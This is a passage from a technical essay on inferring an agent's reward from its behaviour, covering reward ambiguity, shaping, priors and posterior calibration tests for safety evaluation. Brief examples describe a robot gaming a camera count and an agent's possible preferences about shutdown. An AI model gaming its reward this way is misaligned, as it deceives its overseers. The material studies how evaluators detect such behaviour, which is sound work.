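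Consistently wrong behaviour was also less of a problem than noise. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a network trained on enough labelled examples can reverse the error, but random movements remove information that more training cannot restore. On a gridworld benchmark, Schwarzer and colleagues' method matched or beat one that first learns a planner from labelled examples and then searches for the reward that best explains the behaviour, but both methods received the agent's entire policy rather than a few episodes.

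The amount of labelled data needed depends heavily on the task. The researchers varied it using demonstrations in which the arm circled around a wrong position:

| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

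When the labelled states did not cover everywhere an arm might go, some inferred rewards had false peaks in the unfamiliar regions, and arms trained on those rewards went there instead of to the goal. An evaluator who reads the inferred reward without training an agent on it would not trigger this failure, but would still get wrong values for unfamiliar states. Those states matter most for predicting what an agent will do in a new environment, and a single predicted number does not show how uncertain the prediction is.

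A developer could collect the labelled data by training many agents on known rewards. The guarantee would cover the agent under test only if that agent turned rewards into behaviour the same way the training agents did.

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses similar training tasks but keeps the uncertainty about the reward. It uses the training examples, weighted by similarity, to estimate the likelihood of a demonstration under a candidate reward. With more data, its posterior concentrates on the true reward's equivalence class, the set of all rewards that produce the same behaviour.

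### A posterior over goals

The goal-inference system of Wantlin and colleagues comes closer to NPE, because it trains a network to return a distribution. The simulated agent practises without demonstrations or external rewards. It picks a rarely visited state as its goal, tries to reach it, and uses the attempt to improve a policy that takes the goal as an input. Each attempt also pairs a known goal g with a trajectory x, and a second network learns from these pairs by maximising the average of log q(g | x). This is the NPE objective, with goals in place of driver parameters. Given one demonstration by another agent, the system infers the goal and then pursues it.

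The system collected more of the demonstrator's reward than earlier methods did on several simulated robots. After the researchers extended the goals to include the position and velocity of the robot's torso, it also did better at imitating a four-legged robot rewarded for running, jumping or flipping. This suggests that a goal can summarise a wider range of rewards than it might seem. But a goal would not easily represent the delivery robot's penalty, because robots that avoid the flowerbed and robots that cross it can have the same destination.

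These tests show that the inferred goals are useful, but not that the posterior has the right width. The posterior is also limited to one peak. The network produces a distribution over goals for each state and action, then multiplies these distributions together. Wantlin and colleagues show that the true posterior can be written as such a product, and a network built this way imitated better than one that read the whole trajectory at once. But their network uses a normal distribution for each factor, so the product is also normal.

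### How close existing work comes to full NPE

In 2023, some of the researchers behind the mouse study trained a normalising flow on simulated users. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, applied it to three tasks. In each, a conditioned policy produced the training behaviour, an encoder summarised it, and the flow returned a posterior over the user's parameters:

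| Task | Real users | Simulation and training | Inference for all users | Earlier simulation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a menu | 18 | 11.5 hours | 0.2 seconds | 37 hours for one pooled fit |
| Clicking a moving target | 20 | 37 hours | 2.5 seconds | 30 hours |
| Typing on a touchscreen | 1,057 | 29 hours | 20 seconds | not run |

As with drivers, which method is faster depends on the number of cases. For the clicking task, simulating data and training the network took longer than the earlier method needed for all 20 people. The earlier method took 1.5 hours per person, so the network would have taken less total time with 25 or more people. These times exclude training the conditioned policy, which both methods needed for this task.

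Accuracy varied a lot between parameters. In tests on simulated users, the inferred values accounted for 96% of the variation in how far ahead they planned their mouse movements, but only 38% of the variation in their motor noise. For real users, the researchers compared some of the inferred values with separate laboratory measurements. The inferred values accounted for 61% of the variation in the precision of a person's internal clock, 37% in motor noise and 23% in visual noise. No laboratory task measures rewards directly, so an evaluator can check inferred rewards only against agents whose rewards are already known.

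The parameters in all three tasks describe perception, memory and movement, not rewards. Sorting the methods by what they compute in advance shows the gap:

| Method | Computed in advance | Work for each new agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL with MCMC | Nothing | Sampling, with planning at every step | Posterior over rewards |
| AVRIL | Nothing that carries over to other agents | Training two networks | Distribution over the reward in each state |
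| Moon and colleagues, 2022 | Policy for every reward | A search over reward weights | Posterior over reward weights |
| Straub and colleagues | Best decision for every set of costs and beliefs | Sampling | Posterior over costs and beliefs |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Map from behaviour to reward | One pass | Mean reward in each state |
| Wantlin and colleagues | Policy for every goal, and goal inference | One pass | Posterior over goals, with one peak |
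| Moon and colleagues, 2023 | Policy for every user, and a flow | One pass | Posterior over cognitive and motor parameters |

Full NPE over rewards would combine the reward-conditioned policy from 2022 with the flow from 2023, both of which already work on the same clicking task. No published work seems to have combined them for an agent that acts over many steps, although an example may exist in research on modeling road users, which comes close.

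The combination may also be less necessary than it looks, because a reward-conditioned policy also spares MCMC from planning again for each reward it tries. If sampling then took ten seconds per episode, as it did for Straub and colleagues, 37 hours of simulation and training would save time only after about 13,000 episodes. Longer episodes and larger policy networks would lower that number. For an evaluator with a few hundred fully recorded episodes, it makes sense to train the reward-conditioned policy and sample the rewards with MCMC. The flow is worth training when there are many thousands of episodes, or when the record is missing part of what the agent saw or did, so that MCMC has no likelihood to use.

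## Working out which rewards the behaviour cannot tell apart

The parameters of an IDM driver set the acceleration directly, so a recording with enough speeding up and slowing down can distinguish them. A reward affects behaviour only through a planner, and very different rewards can lead a planner to the same choices. Even watching an agent forever, and so learning exactly how often it takes each action in each state, would leave infinitely many candidate rewards.

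A better network cannot shrink this set, because even the exact posterior includes every reward in it that the prior allows.

### Every reward behind one policy

The cleanest result concerns the entropy-regularised agent, the machine-learning version of the Boltzmann-rational agent. At each step it receives the reward r(s, a) plus a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π log π, which is largest when it picks all actions equally often. Let V(s) be the highest total it can expect from state s, including bonuses. Then:

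Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum running over all available actions b

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

The last line is the Boltzmann formula, rewritten using V. Taking logarithms, substituting the first line for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities by watching, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state. To see why, pick any function v and use it in place of V to calculate a reward. An agent with that reward has a value function that satisfies

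V(s) = v(s) + τ log Σ π(a | s) exp(γE[V(s′) − v(s′)]/τ)

If V equals v, every exponential is 1. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the equation holds. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so V must be v, and the agent follows the policy π that the observer saw.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, for example, knowing the policy exactly gives 300 equations for 400 unknowns.

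The free numbers describe the reward the agent can expect in future. Its choices show how much more total reward it expects from one action than from another, but not how much of that difference comes immediately and how much later.

### Two rooms and a door

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. At each step it can stay or move. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Compare two rewards:

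- Reward 1 pays 1 for each step that begins in B.
- Reward 2 pays 9 for moving from A, −9 for moving from B, and 0 for staying.

The agent can reach either room from either room, and under reward 1 each option gives 1 more reward if it starts in B. So V(B) is 1 higher than V(A). Moving from A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 more than staying, and the agent moves with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 71%.

Under reward 2, the agent receives 9 for moving from A to B, −9 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in either state. Ending up in a given state yields 9 more when the agent starts from A than from B, so V(A) is 9 higher than V(B). Moving from A to B yields 9 now but lowers the discounted future value by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving again has an advantage of 0.9 over staying, and the agent again moves 71% of the time.

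The two agents also behave identically in B, so every recording is equally probable under both rewards. The posterior odds between the two rewards therefore equal the prior odds, however long the recording is.

If the door is now locked from A's side, moving from A leads back to A, but the agent can still get from B to A.

| | Moves from A, door open | Moves from B, door open | Moves from A, door locked | Moves from B, door locked |
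|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 71% | 29% | 50% | 4% |
| Reward 2 | 71% | 29% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

In A, the first agent no longer has a reason to prefer either action. In B, it now usually stays put, because it could not return if it left. The second agent gives up 9 to leave B, then pushes at the locked door for as long as it can, collecting 9 with each push. Its earlier behaviour was indistinguishable from that of an agent rewarded simply for being in B.

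### Potential shaping

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, shaping adds 9 for entering B, −10 for leaving B, −1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. Adding these amounts to reward 1 produces reward 2.

Over a whole episode, almost all of the additions cancel:

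[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so shaping never affects how one policy compares with another.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other kind of added reward can make the agent act suboptimally unless one assumes more about the environment. They were interested in rewards that designers add to speed up training. If a robot earns a point for each step towards its charger and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect points by pacing back and forth. If the added reward comes from a potential that rises towards the charger, the robot loses those points when it retreats.

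For the entropy-regularised agent, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. For two rewards that give the same policy, subtracting Cao and colleagues' formula for one from the formula for the other cancels the policy and leaves a shaping term whose potential is the difference between the two value functions. In the example, V in A is 12.4 under both rewards, while V in B is 13.4 under reward 1 and 3.4 under reward 2. The differences are 0 in A and 10 in B, as expected.

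Shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, depends on where the agent ends up. Reward 2 depends on the attempt instead, so a lock could separate the two rewards. An agent with a third reward, which gives 9 for arriving in B from A and −9 for the return trip, would behave like the first agent even with the door locked. As long as the door always opens, every attempt succeeds, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent cares about trying or arriving.

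The two rewards produce the same behaviour only if the discount factor also stays the same. With the door open, the advantage of moving from A is γ under reward 1 and 9(1 − γ) under reward 2, and these are equal only when γ is 0.9. If γ were 0.99, the agent with reward 1 would move 73% of the time and the agent with reward 2 would move 52% of the time.

### What perfect and imperfect agents reveal

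*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives the full set of indistinguishable rewards for several planners. It lets the reward depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action, which adds another kind of ambiguity. If an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for some and lowering it for others doesn't affect behaviour, provided the average stays the same. The reward for an impossible outcome can be anything. Rewarding an attempted move from A rather than the arrival changes only the reward for an impossible outcome, because when the door is open an agent that moves from A never ends up back in A.

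| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| The value Q of every action in every state | Shifting reward between outcomes of the same action, with the average fixed |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | The same, plus potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |

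The Boltzmann-rational agent in the second row plans as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, while the entropy-regularised agent allows for its own future randomness. The two often behave differently, but their behaviour leaves the same ambiguity about the reward.

A perfectly rational agent's behaviour leaves much more ambiguity about its reward. Any function Ψ of the state can serve as the value function of a reward that fits the behaviour. Each optimal action must then have an average reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and every other action can have any average reward below its own value of that expression. In the two rooms, for instance, one can shape reward 1 so that the best action in each room has a reward of zero. Staying in A and leaving B then each have a reward of −0.9. How often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes each mistake depends on the penalty, so an observer can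 work out both penalties from its behaviour. A perfectly rational agent never makes either mistake, so penalties of 0.001 and 1,000 would fit its behaviour equally well. Inferring penalties from mistakes only works, however, if the agent's mistakes really follow the assumed formula.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the evaluator will use the reward for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that all the rewards consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor do not change. If the goal is to train another agent for the same task, any of these rewards will work. The rewards consistent with an optimal policy share the same best policies but usually rank the others differently.

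There is no such guarantee in a changed environment. Suppose the door sticks half the time, and a reward function gives 1 + c when it opens and 1 − c when it sticks. The average reward is 1 for every c, so the agent's behaviour gives no information about c. If oiling the door then makes it open 51% of the time, the average becomes 1 + 0.02c, which is 11 if c is 500 and −9 if c is −500. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens wherever an action's outcome probabilities change, however slightly. For any average reward we choose, some reward function that fits the old behaviour gives the action that average in the new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and find that after any such change the set of consistent reward functions contains pairs at (or arbitrarily close to) the maximum distance.

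These theorems cover every possible reward, including ones that assign 501 to an open door and −499 to a stuck one. A prior that limits c to 10 would keep the change in the average below 0.2, so small changes to the environment may be less of a problem in practice than the theorems imply. But the locked door is a large change, and rewards 1 and 2 both have moderate values, so a prior on the size of reward values would help little there.

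### Reward scale and temperature

So far the observer has known the temperature, but in practice it is usually unknown too. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by ten also multiplies every Q and V by ten. The policy stays the same because the action probabilities depend only on Q/τ. An agent that receives 10 for each step in B and has a temperature of 10 moves from A 71% of the time, just as often as the agent with reward 1 and temperature 1. The observer therefore cannot tell a careless agent with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake.

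The usual solution is to set τ to 1 and measure rewards in units of the temperature. This is safe for ranking policies in the original environment. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred by assuming the wrong temperature for a Boltzmann-rational agent still ranks all policies there correctly. Any other error in that planner can make the ranking wrong.

Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because an agent whose inferred reward is twice as large as another's may care twice as much or may choose half as noisily, which means at half the temperature. Predictions are also reliable only if the temperature stays the same in new situations. If a harmful action is worth 2 less than a harmless one, the agent takes it 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 1.8% at a temperature of 0.5. An evaluator who has seen the agent at only one temperature cannot tell from that behaviour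 how carefully it will choose when the stakes are higher.

### Closing the gap by assumption

Economists face the same ambiguity and, according to Rawat and Rust, commonly resolve it by assuming that the reward for one action, the "anchor action", is known in every state. These known rewards are the n missing numbers, and the remaining rewards then follow from the policy.

They warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. The two rooms show how much can depend on it. Suppose that the true reward is reward 1, the observer knows the policy exactly, and the observer makes one of the assumptions below to fill the gap:

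| Assumption | Staying in A | Moving from A | Staying in B | Moving from B | Predicted moves from A, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the room, and A pays nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Staying pays nothing | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 99.99% |
| Moving pays nothing | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 62% |
| V is zero everywhere | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71% |

All four rewards reproduce the behaviour with the door open. Assuming that staying has a reward of zero seems natural, but it turns reward 1 into reward 2, which implies that the agent will push at the locked door almost without pause. The last row is the solution that Rawat and Rust call trivial, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. In the two rooms, it implies that the agent will go on behaving as it always has.

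Some anchors are easier to defend, such as the one in a study Rawat and Rust describe of people who read serialised fiction and can stop at any point. The researchers assumed that stopping gives zero reward and ends the process. The formula for the policy then reduces to V(s) = −τ log π(stop | s), so an observer can calculate the value of continuing directly from how often people quit. If 5% of readers quit after one chapter and 20% after another, the values are 3.0τ and 1.6τ.

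For a software agent, the obvious counterpart is shutting down. But setting the reward for shutdown to zero in every state assumes that the agent has no preference about the circumstances in which it shuts down, and a safety evaluator may want to find out whether it has one.

Describing the reward with a few weighted features is another assumption. Rawat and Rust note that the number of weights must be small compared with the n(k − 1) numbers in the policy, but a small number is not always enough to identify the reward. Let w₁ be the payment for each step that begins in B, and let w₂ be the payment for moving from A, with the same amount deducted for moving from B. Reward 1 is then (1, 0) and reward 2 is (0, 9). The advantages of moving from A and of staying in B both equal 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂. Every pair of weights with 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 0.9 therefore gives the same policy, and the posterior has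 a ridge like the one for jam distance and headway at a steady speed.

An evaluator can check for such ridges before collecting any data:

1. Make a table with one row for each combination of state and action, and one column for each feature.
2. Add a column for each state, showing what shaping would add to each row if the potential were 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.
3. Test whether the columns are linearly independent. If they are, an entropy-regularised agent's policy determines all the weights, given the temperature. If not, some combination of features is equivalent to shaping, and no amount of behaviour in that environment will reveal its weight.

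Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important kinds of prediction about changed conditions do not depend on which of the equivalent rewards is correct, so they need no anchor. One simple case is adding a known term to the existing reward while the transitions stay the same. Two rewards that differ by shaping still differ by the same shaping after the addition, so they still predict the same behaviour. In the two rooms, if the reward for moving from A were 1 lower, the agent would move from A 64% of the time instead of 71% under either reward.

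### Agents with a deadline

All of these results assume an agent that plans as if the task will never end. If the agent knows when an episode ends, its behaviour near the end is more informative about its reward, because few future rewards are left to influence its choices.

Suppose the two-room episodes last exactly 20 steps and nothing afterwards matters. At the last step, the agent with reward 1 gains nothing by moving, so it moves half the time. The agent with reward 2 still gets 9 for moving from A, so it does that 99.99% of the time. At each of the 19 earlier steps, both agents move from A 71% of the time, as before, so only the final action gives evidence about which reward the agent has.

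Cao and colleagues proved that a deadline can remove the ambiguity entirely, apart from a constant added to every reward. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what the agent receives at the end. There are two conditions on the environment:

- After some fixed number of steps, the agent could be in any of the states.
- Different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

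A chessboard on which every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour fails the first condition. Extra reward for dark squares would never affect the agent's choices, because the agent cannot change when it will be on one. If the reward can change from step to step, the original ambiguity returns.

The theorem also assumes that the agent plans correctly for the deadline. An agent that learned its habits in episodes of varying length may not treat the last step differently, and an evaluator who assumed that it did would draw the wrong conclusion. The evaluator needs many episodes, because each contains only one last step.

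### What a single episode leaves out

The theorems assume the policy is known exactly. In principle, one trajectory can reveal that policy if it never ends and the agent can get from every state to every other. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer can then count how often the agent takes each action in each state. A real episode provides only a few counts for some of the states.

Suppose the observer in the two-room example knows that the reward depends only on the room and wants to estimate the reward for B. In a 20-step episode, the agent might choose the action that leads to B 14 times. The 95% confidence interval for B's reward then runs from about −0.1 to 2.0, so the episode does not show that the agent prefers B. With 2,000 steps, the interval narrows to between 0.9 and 1.1. If the observer also has to consider rewards for moving, the extra steps make the ridge in the posterior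 thinner but no shorter, because they determine 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ more precisely and give no information about how that sum divides between the two weights.

Rare actions need even more data. If an agent takes an action 1% of the time, it has a 61% chance of never taking it in 50 visits to the state. After 50 visits without the action, any probability up to about 6% is still plausible. The action's Q is then probably at least 2.8τ below V(s), but it could be arbitrarily far below. For actions that never appear in the record, a noisy agent's behaviour therefore shows only what a perfectly rational agent's would, that these actions are worse than the alternatives by some unknown amount.

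Some states will be missing from the trajectory. A Boltzmann-rational agent eventually visits every state it can reach, but that may take an impractical number of episodes. If reaching a cellar takes five consecutive wrong turns, each with a 1% probability, the agent will get there about once in ten billion attempts. A perfectly rational agent may never go there. Skalse and colleagues show that its reward in unvisited states can then be anything that doesn't make going there better than what the agent actually did.

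The starting point sets a firmer limit. If every episode begins on the ground floor and the lift does not work, no number of episodes will reveal anything about the agent's reward upstairs. Skalse and colleagues count the rewards in such unreachable states as part of the structural ambiguity. Similarly, if the agent always begins in a lobby that it leaves at once and cannot re-enter, a constant reward for being in the lobby would not affect any of its choices.

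To find out whether more episodes would help, an evaluator can take two candidate rewards, compute the policy for each, and calculate the average evidence per step:

average of log[ π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s) ], over the states and actions of an agent with the first reward

If the average evidence per step is exactly zero, as it is for rewards 1 and 2, the difference between the two rewards is structural, at least from that starting point. If it is positive, the evaluator can estimate how many steps are needed to tell them apart. For example, suppose the alternative to reward 1 pays 2 for each step in B. An agent with this larger reward would move from A 86% of the time instead of 71%, and the average evidence is 0.072 per step. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log 100 = 4.6, so about 64 steps should be enough. A reward-conditioned policy makes this calculation fast enough to repeat for thousands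 of pairs drawn from a posterior. The evaluator can then see which pairs call for longer recordings and which can only be separated by changing the situation.

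## Checking and reading a posterior over rewards

When two rewards lead to the same behaviour, the posterior still assigns each a probability. An evaluator needs to know how much of that probability comes from the data and whether the network computed it correctly.

### What the data leave to the prior

Data can make a whole equivalence class more or less probable, but the relative probabilities inside it stay those of the prior. More generally, let φ be the part of the parameters that determines the distribution of the data, and let λ be the rest. Then

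p(φ, λ | x) = p(φ | x) × p(λ | φ)

The data update the distribution of φ, but λ keeps its prior distribution given φ. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, summed this up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but the posterior for some quantities will be identical to the prior.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward of θ₁ for each box on the shelf and θ₂ for each box the camera counts. While the camera works, every shelved box earns θ₁ + θ₂. The robot skips boxes that are too heavy to be worth the effort, and the evaluator has watched enough of these choices to be certain that θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.

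With independent N(0, 1) priors on the two weights, the posterior for θ₁ is N(1, 0.5). Its standard deviation has fallen from 1 to 0.71, and more choices of this kind can't reduce it further because they only give information about the sum of the two weights. If the prior standard deviation of θ₁ had been 0.1, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.0995, with a 95% credible interval from −0.18 to 0.21. Nearly all of that precision would come from the prior, though the narrow interval could be mistaken for a precise measurement.

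Now suppose that the robot could also trick the camera into counting a box that isn't there. Shelving a box costs 0.5 in effort and the trick costs nothing, so shelving is better by θ₁ − 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the predictions are:

| Prior standard deviations of θ₁ and θ₂ | Posterior for θ₁ | Posterior for θ₂ | Total per shelved box | Probability of choosing the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
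| 1 and 1 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.02 ± 0.10 | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 2 | 99% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.10 | 2 | less than one in a million |

All three posteriors fit the robot's past behaviour perfectly.

Credible intervals can also leave out values that the data allow. Suppose the prior for each weight is uniform between 0 and 2, and the data show that the two weights total 2. Every θ₁ in that range is consistent with the data, but the central 90% credible interval runs only from 0.1 to 1.9. If θ₁ is really 1.95, the interval will miss it however much data the evaluator collects. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed more generally, in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, that in large samples Bayesian highest-density sets exclude part of the estimated identified set, which contains all the values consistent with the data,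 while classical confidence sets extend beyond it.

One remedy is to infer the set of equivalent rewards. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes methods that put a prior on the quantities the data determine, then map the posterior for those quantities to sets of parameters. If these methods were applied to rewards, each posterior draw of the agent's policy would give an equivalence class of rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that a posterior over such sets can concentrate on the true set, but only if the model is correctly specified.

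Robust Bayesian analysis, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) formalises, instead allows many distributions within each identified set. For the robot, an evaluator who accepted all three priors would report a probability of the trick anywhere from almost zero to 99%.

### Rank tests and coverage

The evaluator also has to check that the network returns the posterior that Bayes' theorem would give. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced a rank test for this purpose, known as SBC:

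1. Draw a reward from the prior and simulate an episode with it.
2. Give the network the episode and draw, say, 99 rewards from the posterior it returns.
3. Choose one weight and count how many of the 99 draws fall below its true value. This count is the rank.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of episodes and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, the true reward is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) derives this from the fact that, for a given episode, the true reward and the 99 posterior draws have the same distribution.

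As *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) explains, overconfident posteriors produce a U-shaped histogram, and overly wide posteriors produce a peak in the middle. In the earlier example with a normal prior and normal noise, the correct posterior variance is 0.5. If a network returns half that variance, the true value lands in the lowest tenth of the ranks about 18% of the time, and in the highest tenth equally often.

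Expected coverage is a related test. The evaluator finds the smallest region that holds, for example, 90% of the network's probability, and counts how often it contains the true parameters. In the same example, the network with half the correct variance has 76% coverage, and one with double the correct variance has 98%. This test can check all the weights together, whereas the usual rank test checks one weight at a time.

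Testing one weight at a time can miss errors in how the weights vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies SBC to a model of how language models make decisions, notes that its 999 test cases could not rule out such errors. In the warehouse, a network might draw θ₁ and θ₂ independently from N(1, 0.5). Each weight would pass its rank test, but their total would vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 1, even though the behaviour determines it exactly. A rank test on the total would reveal the problem. When Modrák and colleagues removed the correlation from a two-parameter posterior, tests on the single parameters missed the error, but tests on their sum, difference and product detected it.

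### A network that always returns the prior

A network can pass these tests without having learned anything about rewards. Suppose it ignores the episode and always returns the prior. The true reward and the 99 rewards it is compared with are then all draws from the prior, so every rank is equally likely and the network passes the rank test. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, note that such a network's expected coverage is also exactly right.

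Modrák and colleagues solve this by ranking a quantity that depends on both the parameters and the data, such as the likelihood p(x | θ). The true parameters usually have a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior. In the normal example, this happens 70% of the time, whereas the true parameters have a higher likelihood than a draw from the correct posterior 50% of the time.

In a test with three data points, this check detected an estimator that simply returned the prior within a handful of simulations, and detected one that ignored a single data point after about 20. With 20 data points, ignoring one caused only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. For a fully recorded episode, the evaluator can use a reward-conditioned policy to compute the part of the likelihood that depends on the reward.

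The evaluator can also measure how much the network learned. Hermans and colleagues suggest the expected information gain, the average of log q(θ | x) − log p(θ), which is zero for a network that returns the prior. In the normal example it is 0.35 for the correct posterior and 0.19 for the posterior with half the correct variance. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for amortised inference, reports calibration and posterior contraction by default. Contraction is the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove. For the robot's θ₁, it is 50% when both priors have a standard deviation of 1, but only 1% when the prior for θ₁ is narrow.

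However, returning the prior is sometimes correct. With equal priors on the two weights, the correct posterior for θ₁ − θ₂ equals its prior. Even a perfect network, which would pass every test, would not let the evaluator learn how the robot's reward is split between the shelf and the camera.

Rare rewards need a separate test because SBC and coverage checks average over the prior, so they include very few agents with a rare reward. As in training, the evaluator can simulate dangerous and harmless agents equally often, then convert the network's probabilities to those for an even prior. Among episodes where the converted probability of danger is about 80%, about 80% of the agents should be dangerous.

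### How often networks are overconfident

In 2021, Hermans and colleagues tested the main simulation-based inference methods on seven problems, from toy examples to merging black holes, using 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method, including NPE, was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common with few simulations and with methods that start afresh for each observation. In methods that work in rounds, if an early posterior wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds could fail to simulate them, so the error might grow.

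Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently increased coverage, though not always enough. Hermans and colleagues also suggest relabelling the intervals. In the normal example, the nominal 98% interval from the network with half the correct variance contains the true value 90% of the time, so it would be relabelled as a 90% interval. Relabelling corrects average coverage but doesn't make each posterior right.

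*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) argues that overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence because it can lead scientists to reject a correct hypothesis. A safety evaluator, for example, could wrongly rule out that an agent has a dangerous reward. The thesis presents a training penalty, called balancing, that usually makes posteriors well calibrated or slightly too wide. It also reports that Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, produce less overconfident posteriors and can work with few simulations.

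Several recent applications found only mild overconfidence:

- Huang and Radev extended their 2025 model of people in a room to give each person separate parameters. The posteriors for how far people notice their neighbours were mostly well calibrated, while those for another individual weight were slightly too narrow.
- *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* found slightly low coverage for all three parameters of a damped oscillator. It used 200 test cases, so a measured coverage near 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.
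- *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) found mild overconfidence for one parameter, mainly at the 80% level, in 90 test cases.
- *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) tested a network that infers 16 properties of pairs of stars. Over 4,999 simulations, coverage was close to the stated levels, with slight overconfidence for one parameter.

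None of these networks inferred a reward, so an evaluator can't assume that a reward network would do as well.

### Comparing the posterior's predictions with the real agent

All the tests so far use simulated agents. As Modrák and colleagues warn, SBC cannot detect a difference between the simulator and the process that produced the real data. They recommend adding posterior predictive checks, which compare real data with simulations from the posterior. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, define the posterior predictive distribution for new data x\* as

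p(x\* | x) = ∫ p(x\* | θ) p(θ | x) dθ

To sample from the posterior predictive distribution, the evaluator draws a reward from the posterior, works out the corresponding policy and simulates an episode. The evaluator repeats this many times, then chooses a feature of the real episode and checks whether it would be unusual among the simulated ones.

Whether a check finds a problem depends on which feature it compares. Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 trips, crossing the flowerbed on every odd-numbered trip and going round it on every even-numbered one. It crosses ten times, as expected for a robot with a penalty of 2. But simulated robots choose independently on each trip, so they would alternate perfectly in at most two of every million sets of 20 trips. Counting changes of route would therefore show that the simulator is missing something, which counting crossings would not.

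A predictive check in the observed environment cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards, such as the two in the rooms with a door, because they predict the same episodes. The checks therefore complement one another:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of single weights | Posteriors that are too narrow, too wide or off-centre | A network that returns the prior, or wrong correlations |
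| Ranks of the likelihood | A network that ignores the data, or wrong correlations | A network that ignores a small part of the data |
| Expected coverage | Overconfidence about all the weights together | A network that returns the prior |
| Information gain or contraction | A network that learned very little | Whether the learned part is correct for a real agent |
| Posterior predictive check | A simulator that does not match the real agent | Which of several equivalent rewards the agent has |

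### What more data can achieve

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, proved that the posterior from kernel density Bayesian IRL narrows to the true reward's equivalence class as the data grow. From m training examples (sⱼ, aⱼ, Rⱼ), each consisting of a state, an expert's action there and that expert's known reward, the method estimates the likelihood of a new observation as

p̂(s, a | R) = Σ K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ)) K′(R, Rⱼ) / Σ K′(R, Rⱼ), with both sums running over the training examples

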